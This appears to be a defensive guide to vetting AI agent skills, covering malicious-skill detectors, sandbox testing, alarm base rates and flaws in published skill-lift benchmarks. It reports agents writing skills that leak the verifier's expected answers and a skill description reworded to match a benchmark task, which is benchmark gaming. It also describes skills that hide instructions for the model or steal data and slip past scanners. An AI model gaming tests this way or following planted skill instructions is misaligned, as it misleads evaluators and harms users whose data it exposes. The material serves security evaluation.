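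*MalSkillBench* compares 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. Among tools designed for skills, the highest F1 score was 0.886. The strongest tool found 98.4% of the skills with malicious code but did far worse when the attack was in written instructions. Some tools borrowed from other fields were unusable, including one that flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 benign skills.

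The detection rate of VirusTotal, which ClawHub uses to scan skills, varied by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills were in the test. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the full set and at the top on skills collected from public registries, where most of the malicious skills used the same fake-prerequisite trick. The "scan passed" badge on `invoice-extraction` may therefore be decent evidence that the skill isn't part of last winter's campaign, but poor evidence that it's free of newer attacks.

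Disguised skills often pass static scanners, which read files without running them, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*.

#### Comparing the description with the contents

A reviewer can check whether a skill does only what its publisher declares, rather than search for known signs of an attack. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes a tool that does this with a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network and using passwords. One part of the tool reads the metadata and descriptions and lists the capabilities that the publisher declares. Another reads the code and instructions and lists the capabilities that the skill has. The skill passes if the publisher has declared all of them.

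The exchange-rate request would make `invoice-extraction` fail the check, because the skill's description mentions only reading invoices and filling in a table. Many harmless omissions would also make a skill fail. Unit 42 ran the tool on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry and found a mismatch in 80.0% of them. An automatic classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it examined to carelessness, mainly poor documentation, and 18.9% to hostile intent.

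That second percentage is hard to believe as a measure of hostility. When it classified whole skills, Unit 42 put 5.0% of the registry in a top tier for suspected multi-stage attacks and another 16.8% in a tier for simpler suspicious behaviour, together more than a fifth of all skills. The search of the same registry's April snapshot confirmed just under 1% as malicious. That figure is a minimum, but it is still far below Unit 42's. Unit 42 did not run the skills it flagged and describes them as candidates for review.

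The tool is more useful for deciding what to read first. The classifier classified 96% of undeclared instructions meant to control the agent as hostile, compared with 10% of undeclared file operations. Sequences of actions also matter. Reading a file is normal for an invoice skill, and contacting a server may be too, but a skill that reads a password and then contacts a server needs an explanation.

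*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer comparison between what a skill claims and what it does, without a fixed list of capabilities. A language model sorts the statements in a package into claims and actions, and program analysis adds what it can find in the code. The method then links related statements on each side and searches for matches in both directions, since a single claim may correspond to several steps in a script. It reports claims and actions that conflict, claims with no matching action, and actions with no matching claim.

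Meng and colleagues tested the method on the 500 most-downloaded skills from ClawHub and 133 from a collection built to study attacks. It identified 89.0% of the inconsistent skills, and 86.9% of the skills it flagged were inconsistent. It located only 58.1% of the individual inconsistencies. Reports that something was absent were especially error-prone. When the researchers let the method make such reports before completing its search, its findings rose from 858 to 5,792, of which 5,039 were false.

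Inconsistency does not imply malice. Human reviewers judged 259 of the 500 popular skills inconsistent, but only 41 of the 442 inconsistencies they marked across both groups were undeclared actions. Half were cases of promised behaviour that was missing. The method helped somewhat in finding malware. On the 133 skills from the attack collection, an existing screening process caught 42 of the 84 malicious ones. Adding SkillConsist's medium- and high-risk findings raised that to 53, with one more false alarm.

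Both tools test only whether a publisher is honest about what a skill does, so neither would flag a skill whose description says it uploads every invoice to the publisher's server for "quality improvement". The department has to decide whether to accept that behaviour, which requires someone to read the description against the department's own rules on supplier data.

### Running the skill in isolation

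A sandbox is an environment where a program can run without access to anything valuable. For the invoice skill, it might be a disposable virtual machine holding made-up invoices and fake passwords. The department would give the agent an ordinary task and monitor every outgoing connection. If the exchange-rate request contained only a date and a currency code, the undeclared service would look like a gap in the documentation, but a supplier's name in the request would be a reason to reject the skill.

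Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology have automated this in a tool called SkillDetonate. It runs the skill with an agent and records the requests that programs make to the operating system. It also labels sensitive data when something reads it and tracks the label through files, programs, network traffic and the agent's own text. This lets it detect theft even if the skill re-encodes the data before sending it out. When a skill writes new instructions during the run, SkillDetonate feeds those back to the agent so that any later stage of an attack can appear.

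Help Net Security reports that SkillDetonate detected 87% of real malicious skills and 97% of attacks on a synthetic benchmark, with false alarms on about 2% of harmless skills. A run takes about two and a half minutes, which is several times longer than a static scan but short enough to be practical for a department considering one skill.

The tool can observe only what the agent does during the test. If the agent ignores a harmful instruction, the tool sees no harmful behaviour, but the same agent may follow that instruction next month. This was the main reason SkillDetonate missed real malicious skills. The department can reduce the risk by running several different tasks, including unusual ones that the skill claims to support, such as a scanned invoice or one in a foreign currency. It still can't rule out behaviour that depends on a condition the tests don't include. A test also can't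 show what a remote server will send afterwards, and the affiliate-link skill in ClawHub could change its advice that way.

### A two-stage admission check

These methods produce different errors, so combining them is natural. Badhe and Tiwari built a two-stage admission controller and tested it as part of their evaluation framework, SkillSec-Eval.

The first stage applies fixed rules. It verifies the signature, compares the contents with the signed hash, checks that the version fits the skill's history, examines the requested permissions and searches for unsafe commands. Only skills that pass reach the second stage, where a language model receives the description, permissions and instructions. It judges whether they are consistent with each other and whether they contain hidden instructions, then answers "safe" or "malicious".

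The test used harmless skills from a collection of 327 and six kinds of attack. The attacker either omitted the signature, altered the contents after signing, substituted an old version, requested excessive permissions, wrote a misleading description, or hid instructions for the model.

| Checks | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
| - | - | - |
| Rules only | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Model only | 42.9% | 20.0% |
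| Rules, then model | 7.9% | 20.0% |

The combination did much better than either part because the two parts missed different things. A signature check can find a bad signature, which a model can't detect by reading the instructions, but it can't detect false statements. Only 7.9% of the malicious skills passed both checks, whereas about 23% (0.529 × 0.429) would have passed if the checks' errors had been independent.

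The exact percentages are less informative. Half of the attack types were violations that fixed rules can catch almost by definition, so the rules' failure rate of about one half probably reflects the mix of attacks in the test. Badhe and Tiwari don't give the number of malicious samples, and if it was small, 7.9% could be a handful of skills. They also gave every skill a manifest with room for a signature, but so few skills are signed today that a department requiring signatures could install almost none.

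The model rejects one harmless skill in five, which would irritate volunteer authors on a registry. A single department can tolerate this because it can have a person review rejected skills. A one-word answer is poorly suited to that review, whereas Unit 42's tool and SkillConsist both show the lines behind each finding so that the reviewer can check them.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose SkillDetonate flags `invoice-extraction`. It is tempting to read 87% detection and 2% false alarms as meaning that the skill is almost certainly malicious. That depends on how common malicious skills are to begin with. If p is the share of malicious skills, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

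P(malicious | flagged) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

With p = 1%, this gives

(0.87 × 0.01) / (0.87 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) = 0.0087 / 0.0285 ≈ 31%.

More than two out of three flagged skills would be harmless, because harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones. In a batch of 10,000 skills, the 100 malicious ones would produce 87 alarms and the 9,900 harmless ones would produce 198.

| Malicious skills per 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious | Chance that an unflagged skill is malicious |
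| - | - | - | - | - |
| 30 (0.3%) | 26 | 199 | 12% | about 1 in 2,500 |
| 100 (1%) | 87 | 198 | 31% | about 1 in 750 |
| 500 (5%) | 435 | 190 | 70% | about 1 in 140 |

The right response to an alarm depends on who receives it. At 1%, a registry that deleted every flagged skill would remove more than two legitimate skills for each malicious one. The department would lose only one convenient skill by rejecting it, while keeping a malicious one could expose its bank credentials. A 31% chance that the skill is malicious is enough reason for the department to stop and investigate, or to choose another skill.

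The 87% detection rate was measured on real malicious skills, but the 2% false-alarm rate comes from the synthetic benchmark. The false-alarm rate may be different on a registry's ordinary skills, with their sloppy documentation and undeclared services. If it were 5%, the chance that a flagged skill was malicious would fall from 31% to 15% at the same 1% prevalence. The detection rate is also uncertain, because an attacker who has tested a skill against the tool before publishing it has a better than 13% chance of getting through.

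The same calculation gives a worse result for the two-stage controller. If 1% of skills are malicious, and the controller stops 92.1% of those and 20% of harmless ones, only about 4% of the skills it rejects would be malicious.

### Which prevalence figure to use

The calculation needs a value for p, and published figures range from less than 1% to 80%. Much of the disagreement arises because the surveys counted different things.

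A *vulnerable* skill has an exploitable weakness, usually because of a mistake. A *suspicious* skill has set off a detector. A *confirmed malicious* skill has harmful behaviour that looks deliberate, found by a person or in a controlled run. The numbers for these categories can differ widely within one survey. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, cites the security company Snyk's finding that 13.4% of the skills it examined had at least one critical issue, a category that includes exposed passwords as well as malware. *MalSkillBench* gives Snyk's count of confirmed malicious payloads as 76 among 3,984 skills, or 1.9%.

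| What the researchers counted | Share of skills | Basis |
| - | - | - |
| Any mismatch between description and behaviour | 80.0% | Automatic comparison by Unit 42 |
| At least one security-relevant defect | Over 26% | Earlier research cited in *MalSkillBench* |
| At least one critical issue | 13.4% | Snyk's survey, cited by Trent |
| Suspected multi-stage attack | 5.0% | Unit 42's classifier, without a trial run |
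| Confirmed accidental flaw | 0.8% | Manual review by Li and colleagues |
| Confirmed malicious | About 0.16% | 157 among nearly 100,000 skills, in an analysis cited by Trent |

The formula needs a figure for malicious skills, because SkillDetonate is designed to detect malicious behaviour. Using the 26% figure for defects instead would wrongly suggest that an alarm is right 94% of the time. Figures for confirmed malware also vary by registry and month, as the counts taken during and after ClawHavoc did.

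For `invoice-extraction`, 1% is a fair starting point if the department knows nothing about the publisher. A new account with dozens of uploads in one week would justify a much higher figure. Years of dealing with the publisher would justify a lower one, as long as identity checks show that the files came from that publisher.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the installed files match the reviewed hash, the department has replaced an outdated PDF library, the exchange-rate request contains only a date and a currency, and several sandbox runs produce no alarm. The department now has good reason to think the skill is safe enough to test on real work.

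These checks don't show that the skill reads invoices correctly. A skill that enters subtotals as totals still opens the right files, writes to the right table and makes no unauthorised contact, so a sandbox run wouldn't detect the error. Comparing the description with the instructions might reveal the conflict if the publisher had promised the amount including tax, but most descriptions aren't that precise.

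## Why a skill's stated result can be wrong

The accounts department's only evidence that `invoice-extraction` reads invoices correctly is the publisher's report that an agent solved 26 of 50 tasks without the skill and 36 of 50 with it. Even if both counts are accurate, they could be poor predictors of how much the skill will help the department.

Few publishers release enough material for an outsider to find out why a stated result is wrong. SkillsBench, the benchmark Jiang and colleagues cited on skill lift, is an exception. Its tasks, skills, verifiers and run records are public, and other researchers have examined them.

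### How SkillsBench measures lift

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 87 tasks in eight fields, from seismology to office work. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated environment with the data, a folder of skills, a reference solution and a verifier made of fixed tests. An agent attempts each task three times with the skills folder and three times without it. Everything else is supposed to stay the same, so that any difference in the results comes from the skills.

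The researchers tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness (a program, such as Claude Code, that connects the model to files and tools). Over 9,396 runs, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them, a lift of 16.6 points. Every configuration improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The lift was 28.8 points in natural science but only 12.6 in office work, so the invoice publisher's 20 points would be a good result for its field.

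The average gain was measured under favourable conditions. Reviewers accepted 87 of 400 submitted tasks and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills also came from the top quarter by quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benchmark optimistic. A skill picked from a registry will probably add less.

### Answers inside the skill

To prevent leaks, SkillsBench prohibits skills from containing a task's file names, constants or expected outputs, or the exact commands that solve it. Contributors must write skills for a class of problems, independently of the benchmark. Automated checks and an AI reviewer search each submission for leaks before a person reviews it.

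One of the benchmark's side experiments shows what can happen without those rules. Agents wrote their own skills, and fresh sessions then attempted the tasks with them. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points below the no-skill level on the three configurations tested, a much larger drop than the 1.3 points that Jiang and colleagues cited. Li and colleagues examined twelve of these runs, and the clearest success came from a leak. The task was to repair an unstable web page, and the agent had written its skill in the same environment where it would be graded. The skill listed the faulty components and every page element that the verifier would check, which would be useless for any other web page. With this skill, the agent passed every time, while the human-written skill scored zero.

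Suppose the invoice publisher has released the 50 test invoices, and the department finds six of them, totals included, in the skill's reference document. The agent solved one of those six without the skill and all six with it. Leaving them out of both counts gives

lift = 30/44 − 25/44 = 0.68 − 0.57 = 0.11.

Six tasks, 12% of the set, accounted for nearly half of the claimed improvement. A text search will easily find copied totals but not a rule that the publisher wrote to fit a single test invoice, such as "if there are two totals, use the one in the box", because such a rule looks like ordinary advice.

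### Grading rules that appear only in the skill

An agent without the skill can also fail because it wasn't told how its work would be graded. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) compared the instructions, reference solutions, verifiers and skills in SkillsBench's source code, and reanalysed 7,554 public runs. They found three tasks in which the verifier enforced a requirement that the skill explained but the instruction omitted.

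One task asks for the distance between an earthquake and a plate boundary. The verifier accepts only answers within 0.01 km of 3,878.27 km, a figure that depends on a particular map projection. The skill names the projection, but the instruction doesn't. Zhang and Long ran the great-circle distance (the shortest distance over the globe), 3,552.98 km, through the official verifier, and it scored zero. Li and colleagues had attributed one agent's similar answer of 3,562 km to a wrong boundary coordinate, but the missing projection seems a more likely cause.

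In another task, the agent has to write Excel formulas. The verifier reads only the results stored in the file, and a workbook written by a program may not have any until something recalculates it. The skill includes this recalculation step. Zhang and Long tested two workbooks with identical formulas in all 143 formula cells. The one with stored results passed all six tests, and the one without them passed three.

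The evidence on the remaining task, flood risk, is weaker. The instruction never defines a flood, but Zhang and Long read the source code without testing outputs. The papers also describe the skill differently. Li and colleagues say it teaches a standard statistical method for flood frequency, whereas Zhang and Long say it specifies an official flood threshold.

These tasks matter more to the average than their number suggests. Zhang and Long divided the runs into 1,421 cells, each covering one configuration on one task. The three tasks account for 4% of the cells and 18% of the total lift, because their pass rate rose from 5.0% to 79.6%. Without them, the average lift in this collection falls from 18.7 points to 16.1. (The starting figure differs from SkillsBench's 16.6 because the collection includes other configurations and only 83 of the tasks.)

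Part of the gain on those tasks may be legitimate, since their skills also contain ordinary guidance. To separate the effect of that guidance from that of the grading rules, someone would have to state the rules in the instruction and run the agents again, with and without the skill. Zhang and Long have published revised instructions for this but haven't run the agents. Their audit also left two of the largest gains unexplained, including a rise in pass rate from 0% to 97.4%, but it cleared two tasks that they had suspected earlier.

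Whether this counts as an error depends on what the recipient wants. Li and colleagues advise skill authors to write down the details that a verifier checks, citing the earthquake and spreadsheet skills as good examples. That seems fair for the spreadsheet skill, and Zhang and Long agree that recalculating before saving is sound practice. The earthquake skill's projection is harder to defend, because a person who asked for a distance without naming a projection would probably be satisfied with the shortest distance.

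The invoice publisher's verifier might accept dates only in the form 2026-03-05, and the skill might state this format while the task does not. An agent without the skill would then read "5 March 2026" correctly, copy it as printed and fail. If the department's accounting software accepts either format, that part of the lift does not help the department. The department could also get the same benefit by adding a sentence to its own request that specifies the format.

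### Conditions that differ in more than the skill

Zhang and Long conclude that a skill's measured lift combines the effect of its procedural guidance with the effects of undeclared grading conventions and differences in what "no skill" means. They don't estimate how much each contributes. Their evidence on the no-skill condition comes from OpenHands, the harness used for most of the benchmark's configurations.

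OpenHands has built-in skills. SkillsBench's maintainers extracted the opening prompts of 190 runs and found 48 of these skills listed in 155 of the 184 with-skill runs and in four of the six no-skill runs. The agents in those four runs therefore had skills available, though not the ones under test. Six runs are too few to tell how common this was.

Li and colleagues treat built-in skills as part of the harness, which is reasonable if the same ones are present in both conditions, but the prompts show that they weren't always present. Comparing lifts between harnesses is even less reliable. For the three models that ran both in their makers' own harnesses and in OpenHands, the average lift was 20.9 points in the makers' harnesses and 15.3 in OpenHands. The built-in skills may have contributed to that gap, but three models are too few to establish that, and one of them did better in OpenHands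 than in its maker's harness when neither run had the benchmark's skills.

The with-skill condition can vary too, because an agent may never open the skill. Li and colleagues report that agents opened one of the task's own skills in 46.4% to 99.2% of with-skill runs, depending on the configuration. If an agent succeeds without opening any of them, the run is still labelled with-skill, even though the skill's instructions did not contribute to the success.

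The invoice publisher could easily have made this kind of mistake. If installing the skill also installs a PDF library, and the no-skill agent lacked one, the 20 points include the benefit of the library. The department's agent may already have a PDF library, in which case it would not gain that part of the 20 points.

### False passes by the verifier

Many skill authors have no reliable tests, so a model may write both the skill and its tests. *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. It searches the web for documentation, writes a skill, and revises it for up to three rounds against tests written by a separate model session. The system has no access to the benchmark's own tests, so the researchers could later compare the results from both sets of tests on 84 SkillsBench tasks.

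| | Benchmark's tests passed | Benchmark's tests failed |
| - | - | - |
| Generated tests passed | 33 | 25 |
| Generated tests failed | 8 | 18 |

The generated tests and the benchmark disagreed on 33 of the 84 tasks, and 25 of those disagreements were false passes. This means 43% of the 58 tasks that passed the generated tests failed the benchmark. Overall agreement was 60.7%, but a verifier that failed every task would have agreed with the benchmark on 51.2%.

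Not all the false passes were serious. In 12, the output met most of the benchmark's requirements but counted as a failure because it didn't pass every test. In 11, the output had the right structure but was incomplete or had wrong values, and in two it was entirely wrong. The near-misses would still matter for invoices, since the department can't use an entry that has the right supplier, number and date but the wrong total.

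Yan and colleagues consider the generated tests good enough to guide skill-writing on their own. Their results give this some support. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, adding the tests to a bare version of the system raised the score from 74.5% to 80.8%. Feedback that is often wrong can still help an author improve a skill, but as a verdict on the skill, "all tests pass" from this system would be little better than a coin toss. The SocialMaze score was also lower with more revision, at 82.7% with up to three rounds and 78.0% with up to ten, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the system's own tests.

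A verifier's mistakes don't automatically inflate the lift. Let a be the share of failed runs that it passes and b the share of successful runs that it fails. If both are the same with and without the skill, then

measured lift = (1 − a − b) × true lift.

If test errors occur at the same rates with and without a skill, the measured lift understates the skill's benefit. For the generated tests above, a = 25/43 and b = 8/41, so a true lift of 20 points would be measured as about 4.5 points.

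False passes inflate the lift when the skill makes them more common. Suppose the verifier checks only that the total column holds a number. The agent fails without the skill because it leaves the total blank, but passes with the skill because it enters the subtotal, which is still wrong.

Say a clerk goes back over the 44 invoices that weren't leaked, in both conditions. Without the skill, the verifier was right every time. With it, two of the 30 successes turn out to be subtotals, which leaves

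lift = 28/44 − 25/44 = 0.64 − 0.57 = 0.07.

Verifiers also reject good work. Ten days after the runs with self-written skills, SkillsBench's maintainers changed the tests for a task involving the mass of a scanned object. The new tests also accept answers that assume measurements in millimetres, as one of those skills did. Some of the recorded zeros may therefore be due to the old tests.

### Tests that miss part of the skill

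A verifier can judge every run correctly and still say nothing about operations that no task calls for. Alibaba Cloud now measures this before it releases a skill. Si, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?*, list every testable operation that a skill describes, including choices left to the user and recovery from errors. They then count how many of these at least one test case calls for:

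test adequacy = operations covered by at least one test / all operations in the skill.

One example is a skill for deploying a web application. It tells the agent to look for a private network, create one if none exists, set up a server, and clean up if something fails halfway. A test that starts with a suitable network in place can pass without the agent creating a network or cleaning up.

Three model sessions list the operations independently, and another proposes which ones each test covers. Human reviewers correct the results. Of the 157 skills that went through this process, 57 (36.3%) scored below the 80% that Alibaba Cloud requires for release, and 76 (48.4%) scored below its recommended 90%. The median was 91.3%, but the lowest-scoring tenth scored 39.4% or less.

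All the skills came from one company, whose employees carried out the study and don't report how often reviewers agreed. The skills were scored before their authors had to fix anything, so the scores don't describe the versions that Alibaba Cloud eventually published. Still, these were commercial skills with test suites, and their authors had submitted them for release. Most registry skills don't go through such a process, and their tests are unlikely to be more thorough.

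A high coverage score doesn't show that the skill works, because an operation counts as covered if the test scenario calls for it, even if the agent performs it wrongly and a weak verifier accepts the result. For example, in a sample of 15 tasks, a model judged that OpenSkill's generated tests addressed 88.9% of the purposes behind the benchmark's own tests. But across the full set of tasks, the generated tests and the benchmark's tests gave different verdicts more than a third of the time.

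A test with many tasks can still leave some of a skill's functions untested. All 50 of the publisher's invoices could be single-page PDFs in euros with selectable text. The publisher also claims that the skill handles scans and foreign currencies, but none of those runs would have used its exchange-rate step. If a third of the department's invoices are in foreign currencies, the published lift doesn't apply to them.

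### Chance

An agent may solve an invoice on Monday and fail on the same one on Tuesday. Fifty tasks are also only a sample of the invoices a department might receive. If p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the skill, and n is the number of tasks in each condition, an approximate 95% interval for the lift is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n].

| Invoice results | Without the skill | With the skill | Lift in points | 95% interval |
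| - | - | - | - | - |
| As published | 26 of 50 | 36 of 50 | 20 | 1 to 39 |
| Six leaked tasks removed | 25 of 44 | 30 of 44 | 11 | −9 to 31 |
| Two false passes also corrected | 25 of 44 | 28 of 44 | 7 | −14 to 27 |

Even before the corrections, the published counts are compatible with almost no benefit. After the corrections, the skill could plausibly make the agent worse or help it more than the publisher claimed. The intervals account only for chance variation, so an unnoticed error would make them misleading too.

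These intervals treat the two conditions as independent, although the agent attempted the same invoices in both. A better calculation would compare the two results for each invoice. If the skill fixed ten failures and caused no new ones, the interval for the published counts narrows to about 9 to 31. If it fixed 24 and caused 14 new ones, the totals are the same but the interval widens to about −4 to 44. The publisher gave only the totals, so the department can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

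Chance is also a problem for single-task results in SkillsBench, although that benchmark is far larger. Li and colleagues found a negative lift on 13 of the 87 tasks and studied run records to explain why the skills had done harm. Zhang and Long tested whether chance could explain the losses. Within each cell, they shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" 100,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. After correcting for the number of tasks tested, they found a significant gain on 26 tasks and a significant loss on none.

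On a task that involved grouping clouds on Mars, the skill's lift was 38.1 points in an early batch of runs and −28.2 points in a later one, though its files were identical. The two batches used different configurations, so the difference may not be pure chance, but any explanation of why the skill does harm would also have to account for the early result.

The skills may still be harmful even though the test found no significant losses. Zhang and Long estimate that, with three runs per condition, the test could reliably detect only drops of about 24 points or more in a task's pass rate. They also picked out cells that showed a loss and checked them against runs they had set aside. The average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9, so the apparent harm was probably mostly chance and partly real.

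### Choosing which result to report

Publishers can also produce a false lift from accurate results by running several experiments and reporting only the best. Suppose the invoice publisher tested five versions of a skill, none of which made a difference, and each run had a 52% chance of success. On average, the best of the five would score about 8 points above 52%. A publisher who reported only that version might sincerely believe it helped.

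Some methods of writing skills build in this kind of selection. *SKILLREVISE* (2026) describes a system that runs a skill on a task, diagnoses the failure, and edits the skill up to three times. It tests each version on the same task with the same verifier, stops once a version passes, and keeps the best version tried. On SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 36.05% of tasks without a skill and on 61.63% after this process.

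Part of that gain must come from the extra attempts. On a task that the agent passes half the time whatever the skill contains, four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.5⁴). The edits probably help too, since *SKILLREVISE* also reports gains when other models use the revised skills. A fairer comparison would also give the agent without a skill four attempts, or test the finished skill on tasks that were not used to choose it.

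Zhang and Long show that a selection effect can look like a real improvement. They took a sensible-sounding rule, to load a skill only if the agent scores below 80% without it, and applied it to the existing run records. The rule seemed to improve the average by 2.9 points over always loading the skill. When they shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, the rule seemed to add 4.5 points. On runs not used in the decision, the gain was 0.12 points, indistinguishable from zero.

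The reason is that the rule used the same runs to decide whether to include the skill and to score that decision. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without a skill. It will pass three no-skill runs in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³). When that happens, the rule leaves the skill out and records a score of 100%, although the agent still has only a 70% chance of passing the next run.

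Decisions about which runs to count can have a similar effect. SkillsBench counts a timed-out run only if no completed run can replace it. In the batch for which Zhang and Long had timeout records, 8.99% of with-skill runs timed out, compared with 7.12% of other runs. Replacing timeouts would therefore remove slightly more failures from the with-skill results. The difference is too small to explain much of a 16.6-point lift, but a publisher who reruns every attempt it labels a crash, without disclosing this, could inflate the lift much more.

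### What the skill and its logs reveal

The department could ask the publisher for the run logs before paying for its own runs. How much the logs would help depends on the error.

| Error | Can the skill and its logs reveal it? |
| - | - |
| Copied answers | Yes, if the logs include the test tasks. Rules tuned to those tasks are harder to spot. |
| Undeclared grading rules | Only in part. The department also needs the verifier's code. |
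| Unequal conditions | Yes, if the logs record the full prompt, model version, settings and installed software for both conditions. |
| False passes | Not from the pass or fail labels. Saved outputs reveal them if someone can check each output against its invoice. |
| Untested operations | Yes, by comparing the skill's instructions with the tasks. |
| Chance | Results for each task give the size of the uncertainty, but not whether this particular result was lucky. |
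| Selective reporting | No. Runs that the publisher left out don't appear in the logs. |

Even with good logs, it can be unclear how many runs were contaminated. SkillsBench's maintainers reviewed 2,333 runs and flagged 58 for unusual skill loading or for a skill that had leaked into the no-skill condition. Zhang and Long tried to find the flagged runs in their own data but couldn't match any. They declined to give a contamination rate because the two sets of records may use different identifiers.

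The invoice publisher has supplied no logs, so the department has only the folder to examine. It can look there for operations that seem hard to test and for worked examples that look like test cases. It can't check for the other errors, and if it asks how many versions the publisher tried, it will have no way to verify the answer.

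## Recomputing the result

The accounts department can run the evaluation itself to measure the lift from `invoice-extraction` on its own invoices, with its own agent and model. It doesn't have to reproduce the publisher's 26 and 36, which were measured with the publisher's invoices, agent and model.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Decide whether a program can check success.
2. Collect tasks that the publisher has never seen.
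3. Put the answers and the tests where the agent can't reach them.
4. Run the same agent on every task, with the skill and without it.
5. Label the runs with a verifier that doesn't come from the publisher.
6. Record each run as passed, failed, inconclusive or verifier error, and compute the lift.

The department should also fix the number of runs before it starts, because stopping as soon as the skill is ahead is another way of choosing which result to report.

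### Whether a program can check success

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.68 million skills from GitHub and used three criteria to identify those that could be tested automatically.

| Criterion | What it requires | `invoice-extraction` |
| - | - | - |
| Success verifiability | A test, file, service state or measurement that settles success with little ambiguity | Met: the entered total equals the invoice total or it doesn't |
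| Environment controllability | Software, data, services and permissions that a sandbox can reproduce | Met for the PDFs, not for the live exchange-rate service |
| Task constructability | Bounded tasks, with inputs and expected outputs, at reasonable cost | Met: the department has paid invoices with known totals |

Most of the skills were internally consistent, but substantially fewer met the criteria for verifiable success and constructable tasks, so a well-written skill is often hard to test. These judgements are estimates, because the agent that made them could read the files but not run them.

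The department can fix the one weak point in its own case by saving the exchange rates for its invoice dates and having the sandbox return them in every run. This works because past rates don't change.

### Tasks the publisher has not seen

Last quarter's paid invoices are good test material because the publisher never had them and the books already list the supplier, number, date and total for each. The department should draw them at random, so that scans and foreign currencies appear as often as they do in real work. Forty invoices from different suppliers are a much better test than forty from one supplier with one layout. The department should also recheck a sample of the book entries, because clerks make mistakes.

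Testing a skill on an unfamiliar task can expose rules that look sensible on the author's own material. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a skill on a practice version of a task, then tests it on a version with different data and file names. In one form-filling task, the practice version was a medical intake form and the test version was a small-claims court form. With the skill, the agent failed the court form in all five attempts. The skill included a rule to leave a field empty if the case description didn't mention it, which is right for the intake form, but the court form has boxes that need an explicit "no". A second round of revision on the intake form only made the rule firmer.

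The failure was also narrow, since the agent passed 43 of the 47 individual checks. A reviewer who glanced at the finished form would probably have approved it.

In another of their failures, a skill for detecting invoice fraud gave too little guidance on a text-matching function that treats "Vendor 1" as a perfect match for "Vendor 11". If the department has two suppliers with similar names, the test should include both.

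### Keeping the answers away from the agent

Zhang and colleagues used two layers of isolation in SkillEvolver. The first is the split between practice and test versions. Memorising a file name or value from the practice version doesn't help, because the test version doesn't contain it. The researchers also deleted the benchmark's human-written skill from the practice version so that the system couldn't copy it.

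The second layer is a small program that checks the file path in each tool call before it runs and rejects any path outside a single working folder. The test files and the benchmark's own skill for the test version are stored outside that folder. The program first checks the path against a list of forbidden paths, which blocks attempts to leave the folder through its parent. It checks both the path as written and the location it leads to, since a shortcut inside the folder could point to a file outside.

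For invoices, the obvious leak is the accounting system, which the agent can normally read and which holds the correct total for every invoice in the test. During the test, the agent should see one invoice, the skill if that run includes it, and an empty table. The accounting system, the verifier and the output of earlier runs should be on another machine. Keeping the answers out of the sandbox is safer than forbidding the agent to look at them, because a check on the agent's requests can miss a file that a script opens while running.

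Even with isolation, a skill can be tuned to a test in other ways. In one of SkillEvolver's best results, a revision raised success on a planning task from none of the attempts to all of them. The skill's instructions were already correct, but the agent wasn't loading them. The revision rewrote the skill's description to name the benchmark task, and the agent then loaded the skill every time. That description would do little for a user who worded the request differently. The department should therefore write its test requests in the words its staff would use rather than the publisher's.

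### The same agent, with and without the skill

Only the skill should differ between the two conditions. The model version, settings, instruction, time limit and installed software all have to match, so if the skill needs a PDF library, the no-skill agent gets the library too. Each run needs a fresh session. Doing the two runs for an invoice close together also helps, in case the model's provider changes something during the test.

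Zhang and colleagues report that agents with SkillEvolver's skills used 19.4% fewer tokens than agents without them. But the agents without skills ran on the practice tasks and the agents with skills ran on the test tasks, so some of the saving may come from the difference in tasks.

The remaining choice is what other skills the agent can see. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, argue that an empty workspace is a poor baseline because the measured effect then combines the skill's content with the mere presence of a skill to find. Their NVIDIA framework, ACES, keeps a fixed set of other skills installed in both conditions and adds or removes only the target. Some skills in the fixed set are ones the target needs. Others are decoys, which are plausible skills for different work, such as reading logs or planning a release.

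A tester can also measure the lift twice, once with the target alone and once among decoys. If the lift drops among decoys, the agent is probably overlooking the skill or picking the wrong one, and a better description would help more than better instructions. The department can use the skills its agent already has as decoys, since the agent will have to choose between those and `invoice-extraction`.

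Kevin and colleagues tested five skills on two harnesses while varying how many skills were visible. The average lift stayed between 0.133 and 0.149 with 1 to 20 skills visible, but the average run time rose from 258 to 451 seconds. With 50 visible, the pass rate with the skill fell from 72.5% to 55%, and a run took 1,290 seconds. Five skills are weak evidence for a general rule, but for a department with a dozen skills, slow runs are probably a bigger problem than a distorted lift.

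#### What the ACES score measures

ACES gives each run a score from 0 to 1 on six measures: security, following the skill, avoiding wasted steps, showing the behaviours that the author listed, accuracy of the answer, and reaching the goal. Its version of skill lift averages the six differences:

lift = ⅙ × Σ (average score with the skill − average score without it).

Across 947 pairs of results, from 58 skills in production use and four harnesses, the average score rose from 0.533 to 0.746, a lift of 0.213 (95% interval 0.197 to 0.230). The lift was positive in 689 pairs, zero in 171 and negative in 87.

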